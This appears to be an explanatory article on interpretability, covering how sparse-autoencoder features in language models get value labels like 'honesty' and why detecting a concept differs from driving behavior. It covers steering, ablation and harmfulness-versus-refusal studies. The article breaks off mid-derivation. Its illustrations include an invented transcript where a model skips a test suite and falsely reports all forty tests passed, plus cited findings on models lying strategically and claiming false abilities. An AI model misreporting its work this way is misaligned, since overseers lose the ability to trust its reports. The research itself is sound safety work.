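# Concept-Mentioning and Behavior-Driving Features in Language Models

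## What does it mean for a feature to be labeled "honesty"?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its *activations*, and uses them to compute which word to write next. One of the main tools for interpreting activations splits them into *features*, directions that researchers treat as single units of meaning. A person or another model usually gives each feature a *label*, a short description such as "mentions of coffee and related terms", after reading the texts on which the feature is most active. Some labels name a value, virtue or vice, such as honesty, care, deception or sycophancy. Companies train their models to be honest and caring, so these value-labeled features might seem to measure how well the training worked.

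For example, a developer might measure the average activation of a feature labeled "honesty" across a hundred conversations, before and after alignment training (further training toward conduct that people approve of), and find that it fell from 0.40 to 0.20. The drop could mean that the training removed half of the model's honesty, or that the model used to keep announcing how honest it was being and now simply answers.

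Features labeled as being about honesty can become a smaller share of a model's active features without a drop in its score on a truthfulness benchmark. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter to turn the features of a frozen Gemma 2 model up or down to match a dataset of preferred answers. The adapter reduced the share of active features with labels about honesty, ethics or safety by 43.5 percent in the smaller of two models and 54.2 percent in the larger. Yet scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthfulness, rose slightly in both, from 55.8 to 56.1 and from 61.0 to 62.1. These figures cover thousands of features at once, and a share can fall merely because other features become more active, as features for style and formatting did here. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar shift from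 content toward format.

### From activations to features

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the *residual stream*. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector, and the model uses the vector after the last layer to pick the next token. Below, the activation $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one chosen layer.

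Models appear to store far more concepts than $\mathbf{x}$ has entries, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the company Anthropic. Their encoder computes how active feature $i$ is:

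$$a_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ holds the encoder's weights for the feature, and $c_i$ is a learned offset. The maximum replaces negative results with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{m} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

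Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, and $\mathbf{m}$ is a learned constant vector.

Training minimizes the squared error between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. The penalty pushes the network to use few features for each token. In a dictionary of about 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on the average token, and their sum accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35 percent, could include part of whatever makes a model honest.

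In the equations, each feature has encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$, which determine when it is active, and decoder weights $\mathbf{d}_i$, which are the direction it contributes to the reconstructed activation. Researchers disagree about how much the trained dictionary adds. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did about as well as trained ones on tests of interpretability, probing and editing.

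### How a feature gets its label

The SAE's features have numbers but no names. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical way to name them in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed a second model, the explainer, 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked. The explainer wrote a phrase describing what the snippets had in common. A scorer model then used the phrase to predict which new snippets would activate the feature, and the label was graded on how accurate those predictions were. If the explainer sees only the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, it tends to write a precise phrase that misses the weaker ones. If it sees a range of strengths, the phrase can become too vague to mean much.

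This procedure doesn't measure how the feature affects the model's output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) argue in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that labels of this kind are independent of any influence on behavior. In the example behind their title, a feature in the open model Llama 3.1 is labeled "references to coffee" but is active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they strongly suppressed this feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" rather than "coffin".

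Labels for vices can be just as superficial. Many of the features that *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) selected as deception-related have single-word labels, such as "secret", "reveal" and "disclosure". Other labels read like descriptions of conduct. The SAE features in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) include "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage" and "The assistant should emphasize accuracy and truthfulness". A person or a model normally writes such labels after reading a few dozen text snippets, although the wording suggests that someone watched the labeled model behave.

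A label is better treated as a hypothesis. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this explicitly. It expects a feature to be active on the content its label names, in any script or wording, and counts each failure as a miss. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) claims less for its own labels, offering them only as "brief interpretability anchors".

### Probes, steering and ablation

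A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from the activations. To build one for honesty, a researcher collects activations from answers already marked honest or dishonest, and fits a direction $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ is positive for the honest ones. If the probe also works on fresh examples, the activations carry information that correlates with honesty, though it may also correlate with something else. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses probes that Levinstein and Herrmann fitted to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right 72 to 97 percent of the time on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, when the researchers negated the statements.

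*Steering* changes the activation while the model runs by adding a multiple of the feature's direction, $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$. A positive $\alpha$ raises the feature and a negative one lowers it. A variant called *clamping* fixes the feature at a chosen value. Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers clamped a feature for the bridge to ten times its normal maximum. Interventions often work less well than this. Ronge and colleagues got the best control in the middle layers, while steering early layers produced chaotic text and steering late ones had little effect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that the same intervention can work on one input and fail on another.

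*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average, and lets the rest of the computation run. If the model then lies less, the feature was contributing to the lies. If the model lies just as much, the feature may still have been contributing, because other causes may be enough to produce the lies without it. Yetman compares this to a house set alight by a grease fire and a lightning strike at once, which would still burn down if either cause were removed. *Attribution* uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablation with less compute.

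### Two questions under one label

Calling a feature "the honesty feature" combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is about what activates the feature. A feature can activate when the text is about honesty, which is a *mention*; when someone else in the text, such as the user or a character in a story, behaves honestly or dishonestly; or when the model's own conduct displays the concept, whether or not any word for it appears, which is *enactment*. A *concept-mentioning feature* is active when the concept comes up as a subject, whatever the model itself is doing.

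The other claim is that raising or lowering the feature changes how often the model enacts the concept. If so, it is a *behavior-driving feature*. A feature can be both concept-mentioning and behavior-driving, and plenty are probably neither.

The difference between mentioning a concept and acting on it hardly matters for bridges or coffee. A language model can only write about coffee, so an experiment that makes it do so is enough to justify labeling a feature "coffee". Honesty is different, because a model can talk about honesty while deceiving the reader, or be honest without mentioning it. A steering experiment that makes a model talk more about honesty is therefore not evidence that the model behaves more honestly. The distinction also matters for predicting the effects of training. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found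 that activations from a model applying a value predicted the effects of training on that value far better than written descriptions did (a rank correlation of 0.45 against 0.05).

### Four transcripts

Four short conversations, all invented, pull the cases apart.

- **The essay.** A user asks for an essay on lying. The model writes an accurate one, with Kant and white lies in it.
- **The lying user.** A user mentions that a parcel is sitting on the kitchen table, and a few messages later demands a refund because it never arrived. The model asks for the order number.
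- **The false report.** A user asks the model to run a test suite. The model skips the tests and writes that all forty passed.
- **The refusal.** A shop owner asks the model to tell a customer that an item is sold out, which is untrue. The model declines, and explains that this would be a lie and that the customer is relying on the answer.

Now suppose three idealized features, each with the label "lying".

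| Transcript | Active on mentions of lying | Active on other people's lies | Active on the model's own lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The essay | yes | only if the essay portrays a liar | no |
| The lying user | no | yes | no |
| The false report | no | no | yes |
| The refusal | yes | perhaps, since the owner proposes a lie | no |

The concept-mentioning feature is inactive when the model actually lies and active when it refuses to lie, so as a lie detector it would get both transcripts wrong. A feature for mentions of *honesty* might appear to get both right, by being active in the refusal and inactive in the false report. A researcher who tested only those two transcripts could then mistake it for a feature that tracks whether the model is being honest. Testing it on a plain truthful sentence, such as "eleven tests failed", would expose the mistake, because the model is being honest there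 and the feature stays inactive.

The three columns don't establish whether a feature drives behavior. To test that, a researcher has to return to the false report, raise or lower the feature, and count how often the model still claims that the tests passed. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports similar experiments with features explicitly labeled as deception, and adjusting those features failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. Either the labels missed the relevant features, or the lying came from computation spread too widely for single features to reveal.

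The transcripts also account for the halved feature. Suppose it responds only to mentions of honesty, averaging 1.0 in conversations like the refusal and 0 in all others. If training reduces the number of such conversations from forty in a hundred to twenty, the feature's overall average falls from 0.40 to 0.20. That average would be the same whether the model now declines in five words without naming honesty in the other twenty or tells the customer that the item is sold out.

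### Active without causing, and causing under another name

A feature that is active whenever the model lies could still have no effect on what the model writes. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next step, so the feature may be responding to a lie that is already partly written. A layer may also compute something that later layers do not use. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example of this. The experiment instructed Claude models to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence. A representation of the word appeared inside the network, but in some models, including Opus 4 and 4.1, it had faded to baseline by the final layer and had effectively no influence on the text.

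How strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its influence on the output, even in simple recall. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, one of the five most influential, ranked 70th by activation.

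A feature can also drive honest behavior without being labeled "honesty", which is a harder problem for anyone who searches a dictionary by label. In another test, the same team told the model to forget a word. The model falsely claimed that it had, though it cannot delete earlier text. Raising a feature for "openness and honesty" produced an accurate answer. So did raising a feature for "internal conflicts and dilemmas" to twice its maximum: the model gave the word and explained that it could not really forget it. The researchers found this second feature by looking at what was active just before the reply, and a search for "honesty" would have missed it. The test used one prompt in one model, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

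Similar mismatches occur in features unrelated to honesty. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business competition and pushes the model toward the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The paper argues that a description needs to cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output, and it scores labels separately on each. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

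### What it takes to represent honesty

Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, treacherous turns and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they were careful about interpreting them. They distinguished knowing about lies from being capable of lying and from actually lying. A model trained on many stories of betrayal was bound to form features for betrayal. They also found that features about destructive AI became active when a user asked the model about itself. They suggested a mundane explanation, which was that the model might need such a feature just to explain that its training made it harmless. Claude 3 Sonnet is long out of date, but the argument does not depend on which model they studied.

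Almost everything correlates with something, so a state that merely correlates with honesty has a weak claim to represent it. The philosopher Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a thing. First, the state carries information about the thing, meaning that their mutual information is above zero. Second, the system can exploit that information. Third, exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the thing. Fourth, the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink in stock at the printing works, but a driver uses only the information about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. A successful probe gives evidence about the first two conditions, but only an intervention can establish the fourth.

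Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply the same standard to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They concede to skeptics that any good predictor of text will contain something that correlates with the bridge, and they base their argument on the steering result, in which the feature changed what the model wrote.

The phrase "behavior related to the thing" leaves a loophole in the standard for honesty, because writing about honesty is behavior related to honesty. A feature could meet all four conditions by carrying information about whether honesty is under discussion and helping the model write sensibly about it. Such a feature would represent honesty and have a causal role, but a developer could ablate it without changing how often the model lies.

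## Why can a feature detect a concept without producing it?

A label normally describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. The feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on whether later layers use that direction.

SAE training does nothing to make a feature produce the concept it detects. The training objective depends only on how sparse and accurate the reconstruction is, so deleting every later layer of the model would not change the learned dictionary.

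Models also have to represent many things they are not about to write. After "primary", a model should predict "school" or "care" rather than a second "primary", and to do so it has to keep track of the word it has just read. A feature that does this detects "primary" and helps produce "school".

### Good detectors that steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and steering separately, using hundreds of concepts in two sizes of the open model Gemma 2. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for incorporating the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

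A linear probe was among the best detectors, at 0.940, but its steering score of 0.098 was the second worst of twelve methods. For SAEs, replacing each labeled feature with whichever feature best detected the concept in training examples raised average detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

In a toy example, an activation has two entries. The first is the strength of a concept plus unrelated noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers the concept's strength exactly, so the best detector has weights $(1, -1)$. But strengthening the concept changes only the first entry, so the direction for adding it is $(1, 0)$. Steering along $(1, -1)$ would add the concept but also change the second entry, which is unrelated to it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives a similar reason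 for treating an SAE's decoder directions, rather than its encoder weights, as the representations of its features.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens* is a quick way to see what a decoder direction might contribute to the output. A model ends its computation by multiplying the final activation by an *unembedding matrix*, which gives one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last operation early, either to an activation from the middle of the network or directly to a feature's direction:

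$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and LN is the normalization the model applies just before it. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature would promote if its direction reached the end of the network unchanged.

The logit lens works as well as it does because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction often means roughly the same thing in the middle layers as at the end. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that different layers may represent the same thing differently. The lens also skips the later layers, which could cancel the direction or convert it into something else without changing the lens's list of tokens.

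### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used the lens to separate features that mainly respond to the input from features that mainly affect the output. For each feature, they took $L$, the 20 tokens that the lens ranks highest, and computed two scores.

The *input score* measures whether the tokens in $L$ are also the tokens that activate the feature. The researchers collected between 20 and 100 texts in which the feature was strongly active, and took the single most active token from each. If $T$ is the collection of those tokens, then

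$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } T \text{ that are also in } L}{\text{number of tokens in } T}$$

For example, if the most active token is in $L$ for 37 of 45 texts, the input score is $37/45 \approx 0.82$.

The *output score* comes from an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once as normal and once with the feature strongly raised. In each run, the researchers found the token from $L$ that the model ranked highest as the next word, and combined its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

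$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Take a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Suppose that in the normal run the best token from $L$ ranks 5,120th, with a probability of 0.00001. Then $P_{\text{normal}} = 0.98 \times 0.00001$, or almost nothing. If steering moves a token from $L$ to first place with a probability of 0.81, $P_{\text{steered}}$ is almost exactly 0.81, and so is the output score.

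The rank hardly affects the score in this formula. A token in $r$th place cannot have a probability above $1/r$, so when the rank is large enough to reduce the score noticeably, the probability is already tiny. In practice, the output score is the probability that the model's next token will be the most likely token on the feature's list.

### "Primary" and "hair"

Arad and colleagues applied both scores to Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each layer's SAE had about 16,000 features, and they sampled 100 of these at random, for a total of 2,600 features in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger.

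One feature in layer 8 had a lens list of variants of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The researchers raised it while the model continued the phrase "She saw a". At a low setting, the model wrote about a woman in the distance, as it might have done anyway. At a medium setting, it wrote about a teacher, and at a high setting, it kept repeating "school". The feature affected the output as if the previous word had been "primary".

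A feature in layer 22 had the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its lens list contained only variants of "hair", and at a suitable setting the model continued the same phrase by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Because a model is always predicting the next token, the feature is probably active on the words just before "hair", which would explain the input score of zero.

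Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern was reversed in the last third. The few that did score high on both often made the model continue a phrase, as the "primary" feature did, rather than introduce a topic, as the "hair" feature did. Raising a feature whose list began with "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and raising one for "mission" produced "statement". Each of these words was on the feature's list, which explains the high output scores.

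Features between those two zones scored low on both measures. This is a problem for studying values, because Templeton and colleagues took their deception and honesty features from a middle layer, and Ronge and colleagues got their best steering results in middle layers. A feature there may well affect what the model writes, but through several further layers of computation and over many words. The output score can miss this influence because it covers only the next word, and only tokens that the lens recovers from the feature's direction.

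Gur-Arieh and colleagues found more agreement between what activates a feature and how it affects the output. For each of 100 features, they compared a description based on activating texts with one based on lens tokens. The two were similar in 41 percent of cases and had no clear relation in 13 percent. In the rest, they complemented each other or differed in how general they were. However, the comparison used only descriptions that had passed a test of what activates the feature and another of what it does to the output. This excluded many features that are active on a recognizable concept but have little visible effect.

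### How much does the output score improve steering?

If many features only detect concepts, discarding them should make steering work better. Arad and colleagues counted how often tokens from a feature's lens list appeared in steered texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of the increase from selecting by score comes from the test's design, because the same token list defines both the score and the measure of success.

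AxBench is a more independent test because a separate model judges the text. The table gives steering scores for the 9-billion-parameter model at the two layers that both teams used. LoRA and LoReFT train a small number of added parameters on examples. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction from examples for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

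| Method | Run by | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Wu and colleagues | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Wu and colleagues | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features | Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
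| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from filtering, but they compare their filtered features with scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. Their own unfiltered run already scored higher than those, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or used a different judge. Compared with that run, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. Even these ratios may overstate the gain, because the filtered average leaves out any concept whose feature has a low output score, while the averages for the other methods include every concept.

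The filter makes SAE features competitive with some methods that learn from labeled examples, but asking the model to include the concept still scored about twice as high.

Jørgensen and Hansen, however, got good steering largely without the output score. They labeled features by matching their activity on Stack Exchange posts to the tags that users had given those posts, such as "baseball". On several forums, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though not as well as prompting. The researchers also filtered features by output score, but removing this filter made steering only slightly worse. This surprised them, since a feature that correlates with a topic doesn't have to cause anything.

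This result seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who concluded that activations do little to predict which features steer well. The findings may differ because the two teams measured activity differently. An input score is computed from one token per text, so features that respond to a particular word score highly. Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of a post's tokens on which a feature was active. A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball is likely to help the model write the next sentence about baseball. For topics, then, the same feature may both detect and produce a concept more often than the examples of "primary" and "hair" suggest.

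### Writing about honesty and being honest

None of these scores measures whether a model behaves honestly. A feature gets a high output score if it makes a word on its list likely, and for a feature labeled "honesty" the list might contain "honest", "honesty" and "truthful". The prompt "In my experience," gives the model nothing to lie about. AxBench has the same limitation. In the run by Arad and colleagues, the judge's instructions for rating the concept include "Point out references to the concept in the fragment", so a fluent response that lies but includes a paragraph praising honesty could earn the full two points.

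There are three roles here, and an experiment on one doesn't settle the other two. The right-hand column of the table describes hypothetically raising an "honesty" feature in the false report, the invented conversation about the skipped test suite.

| Role | Evidence for it | What raising the feature might do in the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting mention | The feature is active when the text is about honesty | Nothing visible, or a reply that reads as if someone had just brought up honesty |
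| Producing mention | Raising the feature makes the model write about honesty | "To be completely honest, all forty tests passed." |
| Driving enactment | Raising the feature changes how often the model tells the truth | "I didn't run the tests." |

The second reply would get a high output score, but the third contains no word for honesty. A filter that keeps only features with high output scores could therefore discard the feature a developer is looking for.

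Some features change a property of the text without naming it, at least in grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on a middle layer of two language models and found features for number, tense and gender that many languages share. Activating a single "plural" feature made the model predict plural verbs in different languages, an effect that a judge looking for references to plurality would have missed.

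A feature that drives honesty is harder to identify with a lens than one that drives the plural, which can promote typical word forms such as "are" and "were". The honest answer may be "yes" or "no" depending on the question, so an honesty feature has no fixed list of tokens for a lens to find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own descriptions, which can cover only what the model's vocabulary can express.

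The roles can also influence one another. A feature that only makes a model write "to be completely honest" might make the rest of the sentence more truthful. The "openness and honesty" feature that Templeton and colleagues raised in Claude 3 Sonnet could have worked this way, or it could have affected the answer more directly. We can't tell which happened from a single steered reply.

### Harmfulness and refusal

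Researchers have separated a concept from the matching behavior most clearly for harmful requests, which companies train chat models to refuse. Earlier work had found a single direction in the activations that controls refusal, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on chat models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

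They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refuse harmful instructions much less often when those markers are missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse may form at those markers.

Models usually refuse harmful instructions and accept harmless ones, so most instructions cannot separate harmfulness from refusal. The researchers used these cases to define a harmful and a harmless cluster of activations, then compared the models' mistakes with both. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that a model had wrongly accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it had wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the end of the prompt, the same mistakes grouped by whether the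 model had accepted or refused the instruction. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still accept it.

Zhao and colleagues took differences between clusters to get a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Yet steering a harmless request along either one made the models refuse it, so someone who only counted refusals would have thought the two directions did the same thing.

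To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, Zhao and colleagues described what a user wanted and asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that a harmful request called for a positive answer. When the user wanted to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly". Steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did steering along the refusal direction.

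The last result is the most informative about refusal. Taken literally, "No" means that a request for a bomb is harmless, and a direction for recognizing danger should not produce that answer. The refusal direction seems to push the model toward negative words regardless of their meaning in context. This also weakens the evidence from the cake request, where the unchanged "No" may mean that the model still rated the request as harmless, or may just be the word that the direction favors. The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because that direction produced a refusal in one setting and an affirmative answer in the other, and both fit a model that has come to treat the request as harmful.

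A reader commenting on a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raised a related objection, that a true refusal would mean declining to answer, and "No" is an answer. The researchers replied that they had measured refusal by searching for typical refusal words, and agreed that their direction might work in a "more shallow" way, by eliciting those words directly. They left open whether models have a separate representation of declining. Even a direction named after a behavior may therefore partly be a direction for producing the words that usually accompany it.

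Training can also change one of the two signals while barely affecting the other. Zhao and colleagues examined models that had been further trained to accept harmful instructions and found that the internal representation of harmfulness had barely changed. Comparing only that representation before and after training would therefore not have revealed that the models' behavior had reversed. The researchers propose using the representation as a safety check that keeps working when refusal fails.

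Later work supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) also finds that harmfulness and refusal are separable, and trains models to tie them together so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to refusing. An exploratory project, *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, followed the harmfulness direction through 39 saved versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B. Directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to act as an assistant, had a modest effect when used to steer the finished model. Directions from any later stage of training steered it much more effectively. This would fit the model learning the concept in pretraining and later training connecting it to behavior, although the directions themselves may also have changed.

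*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) comes closest to isolating the production of words. The experiment took a direction that separates harmful prompts from normal ones in Gemma 2 9B and added it while the model responded to prompts about itself. The model kept refusing, but its use of content-safety words rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions instead gave between 1.13 and 2.16.

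The direction is still related to whether the model refuses. Adding it was a poor test of its effect on behavior, because a model that is already refusing has little room to refuse more. But ablating the SAE features most closely aligned with the direction reduced refusals in the matching category.

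## How can one show that a feature drives a behavior?

Only an intervention can show that a feature drives a behavior, and different interventions support different claims. The table applies four tests to the false report about the skipped test suite.

| Test | Possible result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier separates false reports from true ones | The activations carry information that correlates with lying |
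| Steering up | Raising the feature makes the model falsify reports more often | The feature is sufficient for the behavior, at that strength and in those conversations |
| Ablation | Without the feature, the model admits that it skipped the tests | The feature was necessary for the lie in that conversation |
| Attribution | The feature has a high score for one particular false report | The feature probably contributed to that report |

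A feature can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, like the grease fire in Yetman's example of the burning house. A feature that works only in combination with others can be necessary but not sufficient.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran several of these tests on the small model GPT-2. The task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the restaurant, Tom gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". An SAE yielded features that were strongly active when one particular name was the answer. The ten most selective features made no errors as detectors. Ablating one of them reduced its name's normal lead of 3.7 logits over the wrong name by about 0.7 and hardly affected sentences about other names. Ablating fifteen such features at once still left the model correct on 98 percent of prompts.

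The features therefore contributed to the answers without being necessary. The number fifteen makes this result sound stronger than it is, because each feature mattered mainly for one name, so most had little to contribute to any given sentence. More surprisingly, the more selective features tended to have smaller effects when ablated (a correlation of −0.56), although ten features are a small sample.

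*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general reason why detection is a poor guide to causation. Ordinary prompts show only how a model responds to the activations they produce. An intervention usually changes the activation in a direction that those prompts never varied, so two models could respond identically to every ordinary prompt but in opposite ways to the intervention. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical method had ranked first for the task barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was a quarter of the size.

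### Controls

Almost any large change to a model's activations will affect what it writes, so a steering result needs a comparison with other directions of the same size. Random directions may be too easy a comparison. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built steering vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task. They scored each vector on a scale where 1 is the effect of replacing the activations at all remaining layers with those from a correct demonstration. In a Llama model, a vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.82, and no comparison direction of the same size scored above 0.09. In a Qwen model, a vector for turning verbs into the past tense scored 0.54 against 0.18 for a random direction, but a vector for a different task, scaled to the same size, scored above 0.6. A fair comparison for an honesty feature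 would therefore include features for other concepts, such as formality or apology.

Ablation needs a similar control. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed nine features that were active when Gemma 2 2B matched words to labels within a prompt. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 18.4 percent. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6 percent, averaged over 20 such sets. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control in a vision model, comparing each ablation with a change of equal size that is unrelated to what the ablated part computed.

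A researcher also needs to test several steering strengths, in both directions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes steering code that pushed a feature the wrong way, into a range where the output was cut off at zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0, which a researcher could have mistaken for evidence that the feature did nothing.

Strong steering can also ruin the text. Researchers usually check for this with rules that flag very short outputs and words repeated many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that these rules miss much of the damage. In one setting, the rules flagged none of 96 steered replies, yet only 12 of them had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word sequence, compared with 89 of 96 unsteered replies.

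The last control is a judge that scores the model's behavior. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen raised three features together in the small model Qwen3 1.7B, words such as "consciousness" and "existence" appeared in 89 percent of its replies about soup, engines and flat tires. This would count as a success by vocabulary alone, but none of the replies passed the repetition and variety checks. A judge of the false report needs to know whether the model ran the tests, and neither a vocabulary count nor the output score measures that.

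### Estimating a feature's contribution

Ablating features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, which takes too much computation for a dictionary of two million features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used attribution to estimate every feature's effect at once.

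Let $L$ be the model's loss on a completion $C$, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to $C$. A lower loss means a more likely completion. At token $t$ of the prompt, the activation in a middle layer is $\mathbf{x}_t$, and the amount of feature $i$ in it is the projection $p = \mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. Ablation replaces $p$ with its average value $\bar{p} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The effect on the loss is

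$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L(\bar{p}) - L(p)$$

If this is positive, the completion becomes less likely without the feature, so the feature was helping to produce it. To avoid computing $L(\bar{p})$ for every feature, one can follow the tangent line from the current value:

$$L(\bar{p}) \approx L(p) + \frac{dL}{dp}\,(\bar{p} - p)$$

Let $\mathbf{g}_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mathbf{x}_t$. If $\mathbf{d}_i$ has length one, the slope $dL/dp$ is $\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$. Substituting this gives the attribution:

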